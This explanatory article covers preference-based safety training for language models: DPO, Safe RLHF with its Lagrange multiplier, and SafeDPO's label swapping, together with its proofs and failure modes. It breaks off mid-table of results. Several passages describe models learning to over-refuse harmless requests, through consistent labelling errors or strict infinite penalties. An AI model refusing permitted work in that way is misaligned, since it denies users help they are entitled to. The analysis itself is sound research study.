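# Enforcing safety by relabelling or reweighting preference data, and when it fails

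## Preference training, safety constraints and dual variables

Preference training comes after developers have trained a language model on a very large body of text and then on examples of good answers. They take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and adjust the model to make answers like the better one more probable. This works well for making a model useful, but safety is harder because an answer can help the user and still be one the developer never wants the model to give.

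Developers can treat safety as a constraint by setting a limit on the harm in the model's answers and adjusting a penalty during training until the answers stay within that limit. Or they can alter the preference data and then run ordinary preference training. They can change which answer in a pair counts as the winner (relabelling) or how much each pair influences training (reweighting). Altering the data takes far fewer resources, but whether it achieves the same result depends on what the altered data can represent.

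### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as the winner and one as the loser. To learn from such marks, most methods assume that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that labellers choose the higher-scoring answer more often than not, though not every time. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns this into a formula:

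P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0, each answer wins half the time. The higher-reward answer wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and more than 99% with a gap of 5. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so rewards have no natural zero.

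The older way of using the formula is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a number, so that the labels they collected come out as probable as possible. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and repeated updates make high-scoring answers likelier. A penalty holds the language model close to the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

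maximise: average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's answer probabilities have moved from π₀'s. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the model can drift to answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

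### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any one prompt, the best model gives answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In words: take the reference model's probability, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that everything sums to one. The rescaling number Z is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the two models:

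r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a label that contains nothing except the trained model and the reference model, and DPO trains the model to make the labels in the data probable under that formula. For a winner w and a loser l the loss is

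−log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

The expression inside σ is the log-ratio gap, which is β times how much more training has raised the winner's log-probability than the loser's, relative to the reference model. Each training step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, in proportion to a weight of σ(−gap). This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls below 0.05 once the gap reaches 3. Plain DPO therefore already weights pairs by how wrong the model still is about them, and Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

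In the closed-form solution, halving β doubles the effect of every reward difference on the log-odds of the answers, so a small β lets the model move far from the reference model. This interpretation of β relies on labels that sometimes disagree. If the reward gap is 1, 27% of labels favour the weaker answer, and the loss is lowest when the β-scaled log-ratio gap is also exactly 1. If all the labels favoured the same answer, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. No finite gap would minimise it, and β would no longer determine how far the model moves. Any method that makes labels unanimous has this problem.

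### Why helpfulness labels can reward unsafe answers

DPO trains a model towards whichever answer the labellers preferred. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and points to the legal risks, while the other follows the instruction more completely and is better structured. A labeller judging helpfulness alone should pick the answer that complies, and one judging harmlessness should pick the refusal. If DPO receives only the helpfulness label, training raises the probability of the dangerous answer.

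In *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), DPO with helpfulness labels made a 7-billion-parameter model more helpful but less safe. Its helpfulness score rose from −1.5 to 4.3, while its harmless ratio, the share of answers that an evaluator judges safe, fell from 45.5% to 37.6%. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) compared five models built on the Llama family, and the one trained with plain DPO had both the highest average reward and the highest average harm score. Its harm score was 12.45, against 10.63 for a model with supervised training only.

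Labellers do not always rate the more harmful answer as more helpful. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of labelled answers about harmful topics, the helpfulness reward has no significant correlation with the safety label. Kim and colleagues also found that labellers in the data they used often marked a kind, redirecting answer as both safer and more helpful than one that complied. But the lack of correlation across a whole dataset gives little protection, because the two judgments still conflict on some pairs and training follows the labels on those pairs too.

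### Two kinds of constraint

Stating safety separately requires a second score, the cost c, which measures the harm in an answer. An answer is unsafe if its cost is above zero, whereas a reward of zero has no particular meaning.

The hard constraint requires that the model never give an unsafe answer, meaning that the cost c is at most 0 for every prompt and every answer the model could produce. The average-cost constraint requires only that the mean cost over prompts and answers stay below a limit. Dai and colleagues state the hard constraint as their goal but replace it with the average-cost constraint, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible answer is safe. Many later papers did the same, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still presents the average-cost constraint as the starting form. It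 also mentions HC-RLHF and RAD as stricter replacements. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

When a safety limit applies only to the average, very mild answers to some prompts can offset dangerous answers to others. A model whose answers have a harm score of +1 half of the time and −1 the other half satisfies a limit of zero. Kim and colleagues object that in critical uses even small violations may carry significant risk. But a hard constraint puts an infinite penalty on crossing a line that labellers can draw only roughly, which strongly encourages a model to refuse harmless requests near that line.

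### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The usual tool for an average-cost constraint is the Lagrangian, which replaces the prohibition with a price. The price is the multiplier, λ:

L(π, λ) = average reward − β × KL(π, π₀) − λ × (average cost − limit)

For a fixed λ this is the RLHF problem again, with r − λc in place of r. The exact solution carries over:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z

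Liu and colleagues derive this formula for C-DPO, a method that draws new preference labels based on reward minus λ times cost. When λ is zero, the formula gives the ordinary solution, which ignores cost. When λ is very large, the model avoids cost at almost any loss of helpfulness. An intermediate value of λ meets the cost limit while giving up no more reward than necessary.

Finding that value is a one-dimensional search. For each λ, let g(λ) be the highest value that L can reach. This dual function never falls below the best result possible under the constraint, and because the objective is concave in the model's probabilities, the minimum of g equals that best result, a property called strong duality. The slope of g at any λ is the limit minus the average cost of the model that is best for that λ, so the search raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost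 is below.

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (average cost − limit))

This procedure is called dual ascent, a name from textbooks that state the original problem as a minimisation, although here each step moves g downwards. The formula itself takes little compute, but measuring the average cost at a given λ takes a lot, because developers must train the model for that λ, at least approximately, then sample answers from it and score them. Repeating these steps during training is explicit dual optimisation.

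### Safe RLHF, the full procedure

Safe RLHF carries out the search during reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, through three rounds of training, which produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

Each round began with prompts, and from the second round on these included prompts that exposed new weaknesses when researchers attacked the latest model. The model wrote three to six different answers to each prompt. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and otherwise as unsafe. They also ranked the answers in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two questions made the labels somewhat more consistent. Workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

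The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings through a Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, but its loss has extra terms that push the cost of every unsafe answer above zero and the cost of every safe answer below zero. These terms make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, and they can be seen as comparisons with an imaginary answer exactly on that boundary.

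Reinforcement learning follows, with the common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The language model writes answers, the two models score them, and each update moves the language model towards higher reward minus λ times cost. Alongside this, a running average of the cost drives the multiplier:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, and α sets how fast λ changes. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Over the three rounds, the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

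Dai and colleagues also trained without updating the multiplier, using reward minus a fixed weight times cost, for seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4. This is good evidence that a guessed weight is a poor substitute for an updated multiplier, but it does not show that a constant weight must fail. Strong duality implies that in the ideal problem one constant gives the same model as the updated multiplier, and a coarse grid of seven values can easily miss that constant.

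Kim and colleagues count six networks needed during PPO training: the language model, the reference model, the reward model, the cost model, and a value network to help predict each of the two scores. A DPO-style method needs only the language model and the reference model. In their timing, reinforcement learning took 32,957 seconds and training the reward and cost models took about 1,120 seconds each, while their own DPO-style method finished in 1,388 seconds. The exact ratio should be treated with some caution because they were timing a competing method and had reduced its batch size to avoid running out of memory. But the main cause of the gap is not specific to their setup, since PPO must generate and score new answers throughout training, while DPO uses a fixed dataset.

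Safe RLHF also has more settings to tune, including the limit, the starting value and learning rate of λ, and several PPO settings. It needs harmlessness rankings as well as helpfulness rankings and safety labels. The original project screened about 200 candidate labellers and kept 70, and its researchers re-examined at least a tenth of every batch.

### The PKU-SafeRLHF data and the Beaver judges

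Most of the methods that need less compute learn from data released by the same Peking University group. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the large version, which has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 answers with safety labels, and 166,800 preference comparisons. Some comparisons rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, while others give one overall choice. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, small Llama-family models wrote the answers, and 28 people labelled them with AI assistance.

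A safety label marks a single answer as safe or unsafe. The underlying data also distinguishes 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks a law and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups and has lasting effects. A method that uses only the safe-or-unsafe label treats an insult and instructions for causing mass harm as equally unsafe.

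Many experiments use a smaller release, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with about 27,000 entries for training and 3,000 for testing. Each entry has a prompt, two answers, a safety label for each answer, and marks for which answer is more helpful and which is safer. Researchers can use the safety labels to find mixed pairs, which have one safe and one unsafe answer. In these pairs, the labels alone can decide which answer is preferred.

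The evaluators often come from the same family. Dai and colleagues trained unified Beaver reward and cost models on data from all three of their rounds, and later authors use the pair to score new models. An answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. Ji and colleagues checked a cost model of this kind against human safety grades and found that this threshold is close to the boundary between answers people consider safe and unsafe. Still, the unified cost model classifies only 85.8% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, and it agrees with human rankings of harm in 70.4% of cases. The unified reward model agrees with helpfulness rankings in 74.0% of cases.

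The judge's training data is a problem as well as its accuracy. According to its model card, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the judge was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so a high score for a model trained on the same data partly reflects shared labels. Results also depend on the Beaver version. Using the version 1.0 models, which closely resemble those used to train Safe RLHF, Kim and colleagues found Safe RLHF far more helpful than DPO trained on helpfulness labels. Using the unified models, they found DPO more helpful. Small differences in Beaver scores therefore mean little, and a method trained directly against a Beaver model has an advantage when a similar model is the judge.

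### A two-answer example

To illustrate the multiplier's role, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The unsafe answer has reward 1 and cost +1, and the safe answer has reward 0 and cost −1. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 1.

Labellers who judge helpfulness prefer the unsafe answer with probability σ(1), or 73%. Plain DPO, with enough such labels, ends at the closed-form solution. The reference probabilities are equal and drop out, which leaves

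P(unsafe) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 73%

Training has moved the model from 50% unsafe to 73%, without any error in the labels or the optimisation. The average cost is now 0.73 − 0.27, or about +0.46. The two 73% figures match only because β = 1 and the model started at 50%. With β = 0.5, the model would end at 88% unsafe.

Now suppose that the developer will tolerate 10% unsafe answers. That corresponds to an average cost of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so the limit is −0.8. With a multiplier λ, the adjusted reward r − λc is 1 − λ for the unsafe answer and λ for the safe one. The gap between them is 1 − 2λ, and so

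P(unsafe) = σ(1 − 2λ)

Setting this equal to 0.1 means that the odds of an unsafe answer are 1 to 9:

1 − 2λ = ln(1/9) ≈ −2.20, which gives λ ≈ 1.60

| Multiplier λ | Unsafe answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | +0.46 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | −0.46 |
| 1.6 | 10% | −0.80 |
| 3 | 0.7% | −0.99 |

A model that is unsafe half the time would still meet a limit of zero. The table has no row for the hard constraint because no finite multiplier brings the unsafe share to exactly zero.

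In this example, one line of algebra gives the multiplier λ. A real model has countless possible answers and the developer has no list of their rewards and costs, so the developer has to search for λ. Dual ascent from λ = 0 with a step of 1 moves λ to 1.26, then 1.42, then 1.49, and each update requires measuring a newly adjusted model. The multiplier also depends on the rewards and on β. If the unsafe answer had a reward of 3, the same limit would require a multiplier of 2.6, while the original rewards with β at 0.1 would require about 0.6.

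Relabelling is meant to avoid the search for the right multiplier by enforcing safety in the data. According to the summary in *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO flips every pair with an unsafe winner and a safe loser before training begins. Reweighting keeps the original winners but gives less weight to pairs whose winner is the more harmful answer. The aim is for ordinary DPO to then produce a policy close to the one the right multiplier would have given.

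## How SafeDPO swaps labels, and what its proof covers

SafeDPO is one of the simplest relabelling methods. It uses the helpfulness labels that DPO already needs and one safety label per answer, without a reward model or a cost model. Kim and colleagues prove that its loss has the same ideal solution as the hard-constrained problem. The proof assumes correct labels, complete data and perfect optimisation, so its value for a real model depends on how much goes wrong when those assumptions fail.

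### Three rules and a margin

Before training, SafeDPO checks the safety labels of each preference pair and applies one of three rules:

- If the winner is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, swap them.
- If both answers are unsafe, drop the pair.

The rules don't depend on how much more helpful the original winner was, so a bare refusal beats any unsafe answer, however helpful. When both answers are safe, the pair keeps its helpfulness label, so the model can still learn to prefer a useful safe answer to a refusal.

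Training then uses the DPO loss with one extra term:

−log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) − (h_l − h_w)Δ )

Here h is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. After the swap, h_l − h_w is 1 for a mixed pair and 0 for a pair of safe answers, so the safety margin Δ affects only mixed pairs. With Δ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO on relabelled data. In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues set Δ to 10 and β to 0.1.

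The margin keeps a mixed pair influencing the model for longer. With Δ = 10, the pair's weight starts at 0.99995 instead of plain DPO's 0.5, and falls below 0.05 only when the log-ratio gap reaches about 13 instead of 3. At β = 0.1, a gap of 13 means training has multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser by e¹³⁰. This is less extreme than it looks, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each answer has 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the winner, and lower that of each token in the loser, by a factor of about 1.4.

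With a much larger Δ, the weight stays near 1, so every training step lowers the unsafe answer's probability at full strength, no matter how low it already is. Kim and colleagues link such updates to degenerate text and recommend a Δ between 0 and 10.

### From the hard constraint to swapped labels

Kim and colleagues start from the hard-constrained problem and move the constraint into the reward:

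r_c(y) = r(y) if y is safe, and −∞ if y is unsafe

They then replace r with r_c in the closed-form solution behind DPO. Since exp(−∞) = 0, every unsafe answer gets probability zero. The safe answers share all the probability, in proportion to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose the two-answer example also has a third answer, which declines the dangerous request but offers useful help, so it is safe and has a reward of 1. The reference model gives 50% to the unsafe answer and 25% each to the refusal and the useful safe answer, and β = 1. The ideal policy then gives 0% to the unsafe answer, 27% to the refusal and 73% to the useful safe answer, so the hard constraint does not make the ideal policy refuse everything.

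Three propositions connect this policy to the training loss. Proposition 4.2 justifies the infinite penalty. Kim and colleagues subtract a finite penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer and show that, as C grows, the best policy converges to the best policy under the hard constraint. If the penalised policy gives unsafe answers a total probability of at most ε, the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities, summed over all answers, total at most 2ε. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, they called the two sets of solutions equivalent. In the conference version, they claim only convergence, which is what they prove.

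Proposition 4.3 justifies the three rules. Nobody can collect labels from people who judge by r_c, but we can work out what those labels would be. For two safe answers, r_c equals r, so the existing helpfulness labels have the right distribution. For one safe and one unsafe answer, the reward gap is infinite, so the safe answer wins with probability 1, as it does after swapping.

When both answers are unsafe, the formula subtracts minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined. Kim and colleagues treat these pairs as outside the ideal distribution and discard them. The paper's first version kept them, ordered by helpfulness, and its proof treated the difference between the two infinite penalties as the ordinary reward gap. Training on those pairs would have taught the model to prefer the more helpful of two unsafe answers.

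Kim and colleagues state in Proposition 4.4 that the margin Δ leaves the set of ideal solutions unchanged. The ideal policy gives unsafe answers zero probability, so the gap between safe and unsafe answers is already infinite and adding Δ does not widen it. The paper's first version wrote this as ∞ + Δ = ∞. The argument works only because the gap is infinite. At any finite point in training, Δ does change the model, which is why they added it.

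### How large a finite penalty would be enough

The proof relies on Assumption 4.1, which requires the reference model to give safe answers a total probability of at least δ for every prompt, with δ above zero. Kim and colleagues consider this mild because a refusal is always possible. The first version of the assumption required a single safe answer with probability δ. That is a stronger requirement than it sounds, because a refusal of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million.

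The proof also assumes that rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Under these assumptions, the best penalised policy gives unsafe answers a total probability of at most ε whenever

C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β ln((1 − δ)/δ) + β ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The reward range offsets the largest helpfulness advantage an unsafe answer could have. The term with δ offsets the reference model's initial tendency to give unsafe answers, and the term with ε reduces the remaining share of unsafe answers to the chosen level.

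Kim and colleagues give no numerical example of the bound, but a hypothetical one shows how it behaves. Suppose that rewards span 10 points, β is 0.1, safe answers have a probability of at least 1%, and the developer will accept 0.1% unsafe answers. The required penalty is then 10 + 0.46 + 0.69, or 11.15, and the 10 is there to outweigh any difference in helpfulness. Tightening the limit from 0.1% to one in a million adds only another 0.69.

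The bound is exact in the two-answer example. Rewards there span 1 point, β is 1 and δ is 50%, so a limit of 10% unsafe answers requires C = 1 + 0 + 2.20 = 3.20. The multiplier that met the same limit was 1.6. The unsafe answer had a cost of +1 and the safe answer −1, so that multiplier separated them by 2 × 1.6 = 3.2.

### What happens to β when one answer always wins

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the gap that minimizes the loss on a pair, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. When the labels are unanimous, p is 1 and the best gap is infinite. After SafeDPO's relabelling, p is 1 for every correctly labelled mixed pair, because no copy remains in which the unsafe answer wins. The paper's later results on how well DPO can approximate human preferences assume that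 p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so they do not cover these pairs.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) described how the penalty that should hold the model near the reference model weakens as the labels become more deterministic. If one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them. The closed-form solution then gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever the value of β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

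A hard constraint is supposed to give unsafe answers zero probability, so this does not refute Kim and colleagues' proof. The ideal policy can also be close to the reference model in KL divergence. If all safe answers have the same reward, the ideal policy is the reference model restricted to its safe answers, and its KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/s), where s is the reference model's share of safe answers. That is 0.69 if half its answers are safe and 4.6 if only 1% are. β still controls how strongly rewards affect the relative probabilities of safe answers. The SafeDPO paper does not spell out these points about KL divergence and β, but both follow from its closed-form policy.

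The difficulty arises because training moves towards the ideal policy in small steps and never reaches it. On a mixed pair, every step goes in the same direction, and the steps only get smaller until training ends. The pull back towards the reference model doesn't balance the pull of the label at any gap. β therefore affects how quickly the model moves on these pairs but doesn't limit how far it goes.

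The remaining risk then depends on when training stops, as a small calculation, again not from the paper, shows. In the two-answer example with β = 1 and no margin, gradient descent applied directly to the gap with a step size of 1 lowers the probability of the unsafe answer from 50% to about 9% after 10 steps, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. A developer who stopped after 100 steps could not have predicted the remaining 1% from the proof.

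Plain DPO can run into the same problem when data are scarce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the case of an answer that 80% of people prefer, which three labels will all favour 51% of the time. More labels would eventually reveal the disagreement and restore a finite optimum, but they make no difference for a swapped pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning suffers less because a separate reward model tends to underfit, so its scores stay finite and the penalty remains effective.

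They note that stopping training early can limit the damage, and they propose a different loss, IPO (identity preference optimisation), whose target is a finite gap between winner and loser. *Suan* (2026) likewise describes IPO as a way to keep this gap from growing without bound.

SafeDPO's guarantees cannot all carry over to IPO, although Kim and colleagues say that its rules and margin can be combined with IPO and other losses and keep the same guarantees. The first version of their paper gives the IPO loss as (gap − 1)², which is lowest at a gap of 1. In the two-answer example, that leaves the unsafe answer with a probability of 27% if β is 1 and about 0.005% if β is 0.1. β again limits the movement, but the probability stays above zero. Adding Δ moves the target from 1 to 1 + Δ, so Proposition 4.4 fails for IPO too. Any loss with a finite target on mixed pairs fails to give the unsafe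 answer the probability of exactly zero that the hard constraint requires.

Overfitting may have causes other than unlimited gaps. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports severe overfitting in safety training with preference methods such as DPO, but attributes it to a difference in how well the model comprehends the preferred and dispreferred answers. This result makes overfitting a realistic concern, though it doesn't show that unanimous labels cause it.

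### Answers and prompts that the data leave out

The three propositions concern losses averaged over the whole distribution of prompts and answers. If the labels are right, the data cover every answer, and the model can represent any policy, minimizing the loss gives the ideal policy. In practice, Kim and colleagues trained for three passes over about 27,000 pairs.

A language model cannot reach the ideal exactly, because it chooses each token through a softmax, a function that gives every possible token a positive probability. Every unsafe answer therefore has some chance of appearing. This would hardly matter if the chance were tiny for all unsafe answers. Answers missing from the data are a more serious problem.

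*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows this for IPO with three answers, of which the data compare only two. The loss fixes the ratio between those two answers' probabilities, so a policy can fit the loss perfectly while moving probability to the third answer, with no bound on its divergence from the reference model.

The same construction works for SafeDPO if the two-answer example also includes an unsafe answer that appears in no pair. A model could then give a probability of 1% to the safe answer, almost nothing to the known unsafe answer and nearly 99% to the unseen unsafe answer. Its loss can be as close to zero as that of an almost perfectly safe model. Real networks generalise, so making one unsafe answer less likely usually makes similar ones less likely too, but the proof does not establish how far this effect reaches.

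Wills and colleagues point out a related weakness of pairwise losses, which is that both answers can lose probability even while the ratio between them shifts toward the winner. This fall in the winner's probability is called likelihood displacement, and the loss on that pair does not determine which other answers gain probability.

Because SafeDPO discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe, it also learns nothing from prompts that appear only in such pairs. These are likely to be the prompts on which safety training is most needed. Suppose the model that supplied the answers complied with one dangerous prompt 90% of the time and with another 10% of the time. If the two answers in each pair were independent, SafeDPO would discard 81% of the pairs for the first prompt and 1% for the second.

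*BSO* defends discarding pairs in which both answers are unsafe, arguing that ranking two answers of nearly zero probability provides no useful signal. That holds at the end of ideal training but not at the start. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the Beaver cost model classified more than half of the reference model's answers as unsafe. Keeping the pairs would not solve the problem, because a pairwise loss can rank one answer above the other but cannot lower the probability of both because they are unsafe. A developer who wanted to use these prompts could write a safe answer for each and pair it with the unsafe ones.

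### When the safety labels are wrong

Kim and colleagues' proof does not cover errors in the safety labels, but the two-answer example shows their effect. Suppose the safety labels are reversed in 5% of the copies of the pair. The rules then make the unsafe answer the winner in those copies. Without a margin, the loss is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.95, a gap of 2.94. With β = 1, the ideal model gives the unsafe answer 5% of the time.

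A 5% error rate leads to 5% unsafe answers here because β is 1 and the reference model starts at 50%. With β = 0.5, the unsafe share would be 0.3%, and with β = 0.1 it would be far below one in a billion. With a small β, the ideal solution more strongly favours the label most often given to a pair, so occasional random errors do little harm there if the same pair appears many times.

Label errors also undermine the claim that the margin does not change the optimum. When labels disagree, the best gap is finite, and Δ shifts it. With 5% of labels reversed, β = 1 and Δ = 10, the best gap is about 12.9, and the unsafe share drops from 5% to about 2.5 in a million. The shift helps in this case, but Proposition 4.4 holds only when no mixed pair has its labels reversed.

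Labellers who make the same mistake every time cause a different problem, because collecting more data only repeats the error. The table shows the ideal result for several such errors, with β = 1 and no margin.

| Labelling error | What SafeDPO does with the pair | Unsafe answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | Makes the safe answer the winner every time | 0% |
| Both labels reversed in 5% of copies | Makes the unsafe answer the winner in 5% | 5% |
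| Unsafe answer always marked safe | Leaves the helpfulness labels in place | 73% |
| Safe answer always marked unsafe | Drops every copy | 50%, unchanged from the reference model |

In the last row, the pair drops out because both answers are now labelled unsafe. The outcome is different when another safe answer is available, as in the three-answer example. Suppose labellers always mark the useful safe answer there as unsafe because it mentions an alarming subject. The refusal then wins every comparison with it, and the ideal policy gives the refusal 100% instead of 27%. Because the penalty is infinite, no reward or value of β can restore the useful answer. Consistent labelling errors like this are one way a model could learn to over-refuse.

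A real dataset rarely contains many copies of the same pair, so a randomly mislabelled pair may have no correctly labelled copies to offset it. Whether such mistakes cancel out depends on how the network generalises across similar pairs. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues warn that SafeDPO trained on flawed safety data could fail to block harmful answers or "provide a false sense of security".

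### Swapping as an infinite multiplier

Kim and colleagues described their approach in that first version as "a penalty method with an infinite penalty coefficient". If the cost of an answer is its safety label h, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the adjusted reward is r − λh, and the multiplier λ has the same effect as the penalty C.

If a developer redraws the labels in the two-answer example according to this adjusted reward, the safe answer wins with probability σ(λ − 1). It wins 27% of the time with λ = 0, 73% with λ = 2, 90% with λ = 3.2, and 98% with λ = 5. SafeDPO's swap makes the safe answer win every time, which no finite λ can do, so the swap corresponds to an infinite multiplier on the safety label.

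*BSO* explains the swap by noting that any C larger than the helpfulness advantage reverses the preference. In the example, a C of 2 does make the safe answer more likely to win, but the unsafe answer should still win 27% of the labels. Swapping every label therefore goes much further than reversing which answer is more likely to win.

An infinite multiplier may suit a developer who wants no unsafe answers, but one who would accept 10% in exchange for a more helpful model cannot set that limit in SafeDPO. According to Kim and colleagues' proposition, Δ does not change the ideal solution, so it cannot set a tolerance. In practice, Δ and the length of training both affect how many unsafe answers remain, but no formula connects them to a chosen limit. Explicit dual optimisation would lower the multiplier whenever the model was safer than the limit required, but fixed swapped labels cannot do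 this. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that strict safety comes "at the cost of conservativeness".

### What counts as a guarantee

Kim and colleagues describe SafeDPO's training objective as provably equivalent to the original hard-constrained safety problem. Their guarantee concerns the objective, so it means that an idealised learner that minimised the loss completely would arrive at the policy that solves that problem.

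Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, place SafeDPO among methods that are mainly empirical and offer no theoretical guarantees on "the output policies", meaning the policies an algorithm returns after training on a limited amount of data. They prove such a guarantee for their own method, PD-DPO. With high probability, the policy's loss of reward and its violation of the cost limit stay within bounds that depend on the data and the number of updates. The SafeDPO paper has no comparable result, and its propositions don't take into account the number of preference pairs.

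Wei and colleagues' criticism is therefore fair, but their account of SafeDPO contains two mistakes. They list it with the methods that replace the hard constraint with an average-cost constraint, and they say that it reorders preference data using trained reward and cost models. SafeDPO keeps the hard constraint and uses no such models. Wei and colleagues' own theorem covers only the average-cost constraint. They consider the hard constraint difficult to solve with neural networks because it applies to every possible answer. The two papers' guarantees apply to different problems, so PD-DPO's bound does not supply what is missing from SafeDPO's proof.

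*BSO* makes a narrower objection. It accepts the link between a very large penalty and the hard constraint but calls the margin, Δ, a heuristic because Kim and colleagues add it without deriving it from the objective. They add it because swapping alone might suppress unsafe answers only gradually. Proposition 4.4 shows that the margin does no harm to the ideal solution, but it does not show why the loss should contain it.

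*BSO* derives a margin term of the same form as SafeDPO's from a finite penalty C on unsafe answers, and concludes that the resulting loss is exactly SafeDPO's. The formulas match if Δ = C, but they are applied to different labels. The derivation in *BSO* uses the original helpfulness labels, for which a finite C gives a finite optimum. SafeDPO adds the margin after swapping, when the labels already imply an infinite penalty. The derivation shows where such a term can come from, but not that SafeDPO needs one in addition to swapping labels.

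*BSO* uses the word "guarantee" in much the same sense as Kim and colleagues. Its theorem states that minimising the loss recovers the best policy for the chosen penalty if the model has enough capacity and the data cover every case. Like SafeDPO's propositions, the theorem does not bound how often a network trained on a finite dataset will give an unsafe answer.

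## SafeDPO in its authors' own tests

The proof behind SafeDPO assumes complete data and perfect training, so experiments are needed to test how well the method works on a real model. Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and compared it with seven other models, using a cost model, GPT-4 and human raters as judges. SafeDPO gave far fewer unsafe answers than DPO trained on helpfulness labels and was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. It also refused more harmless requests than any of the other models.

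### Models, baselines and judges

The experiments started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B built on Llama 2. Kim and colleagues first gave it three passes of ordinary supervised training on the dataset, without preference labels. The result was the reference model, and they used it as the starting point for SafeDPO, for Safe RLHF and for three versions of plain DPO:

- DPO-Helpful uses the helpfulness labels.
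- DPO-Harmless uses the labels that mark the safer answer in each pair.
- DPO-SafeBetter uses the helpfulness labels but leaves out every pair whose winner is unsafe.

The tests also included SACPO and P-SACPO, which train for helpfulness first and then for safety. The tests used the developers' released models for both, so differences in starting point or settings may explain part of the gap in scores.

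Each model wrote one answer to each of 798 test prompts. The unified Beaver models scored every answer for reward and cost, with zero cost as the usual threshold for harmlessness. Kim and colleagues rescaled helpfulness so that the reference model scored 0 and DPO-Helpful scored 10. GPT-4 gave separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores on a scale up to 10, and an answer counted as harmless if its harmlessness score was above 5. Human raters judged a smaller sample of answers from three of the models.

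### Safety and helpfulness scores

| Method | Helpfulness (Beaver) | Harmless ratio (Beaver) | Helpfulness (GPT-4) | Harmless ratio (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0 | 45.5% | 4.3 | 53.0% |
| DPO-Helpful | 10.0 | 37.6% | 4.3 | 43.4% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 9.1 | 49.7% | 5.4 | 58.6% |
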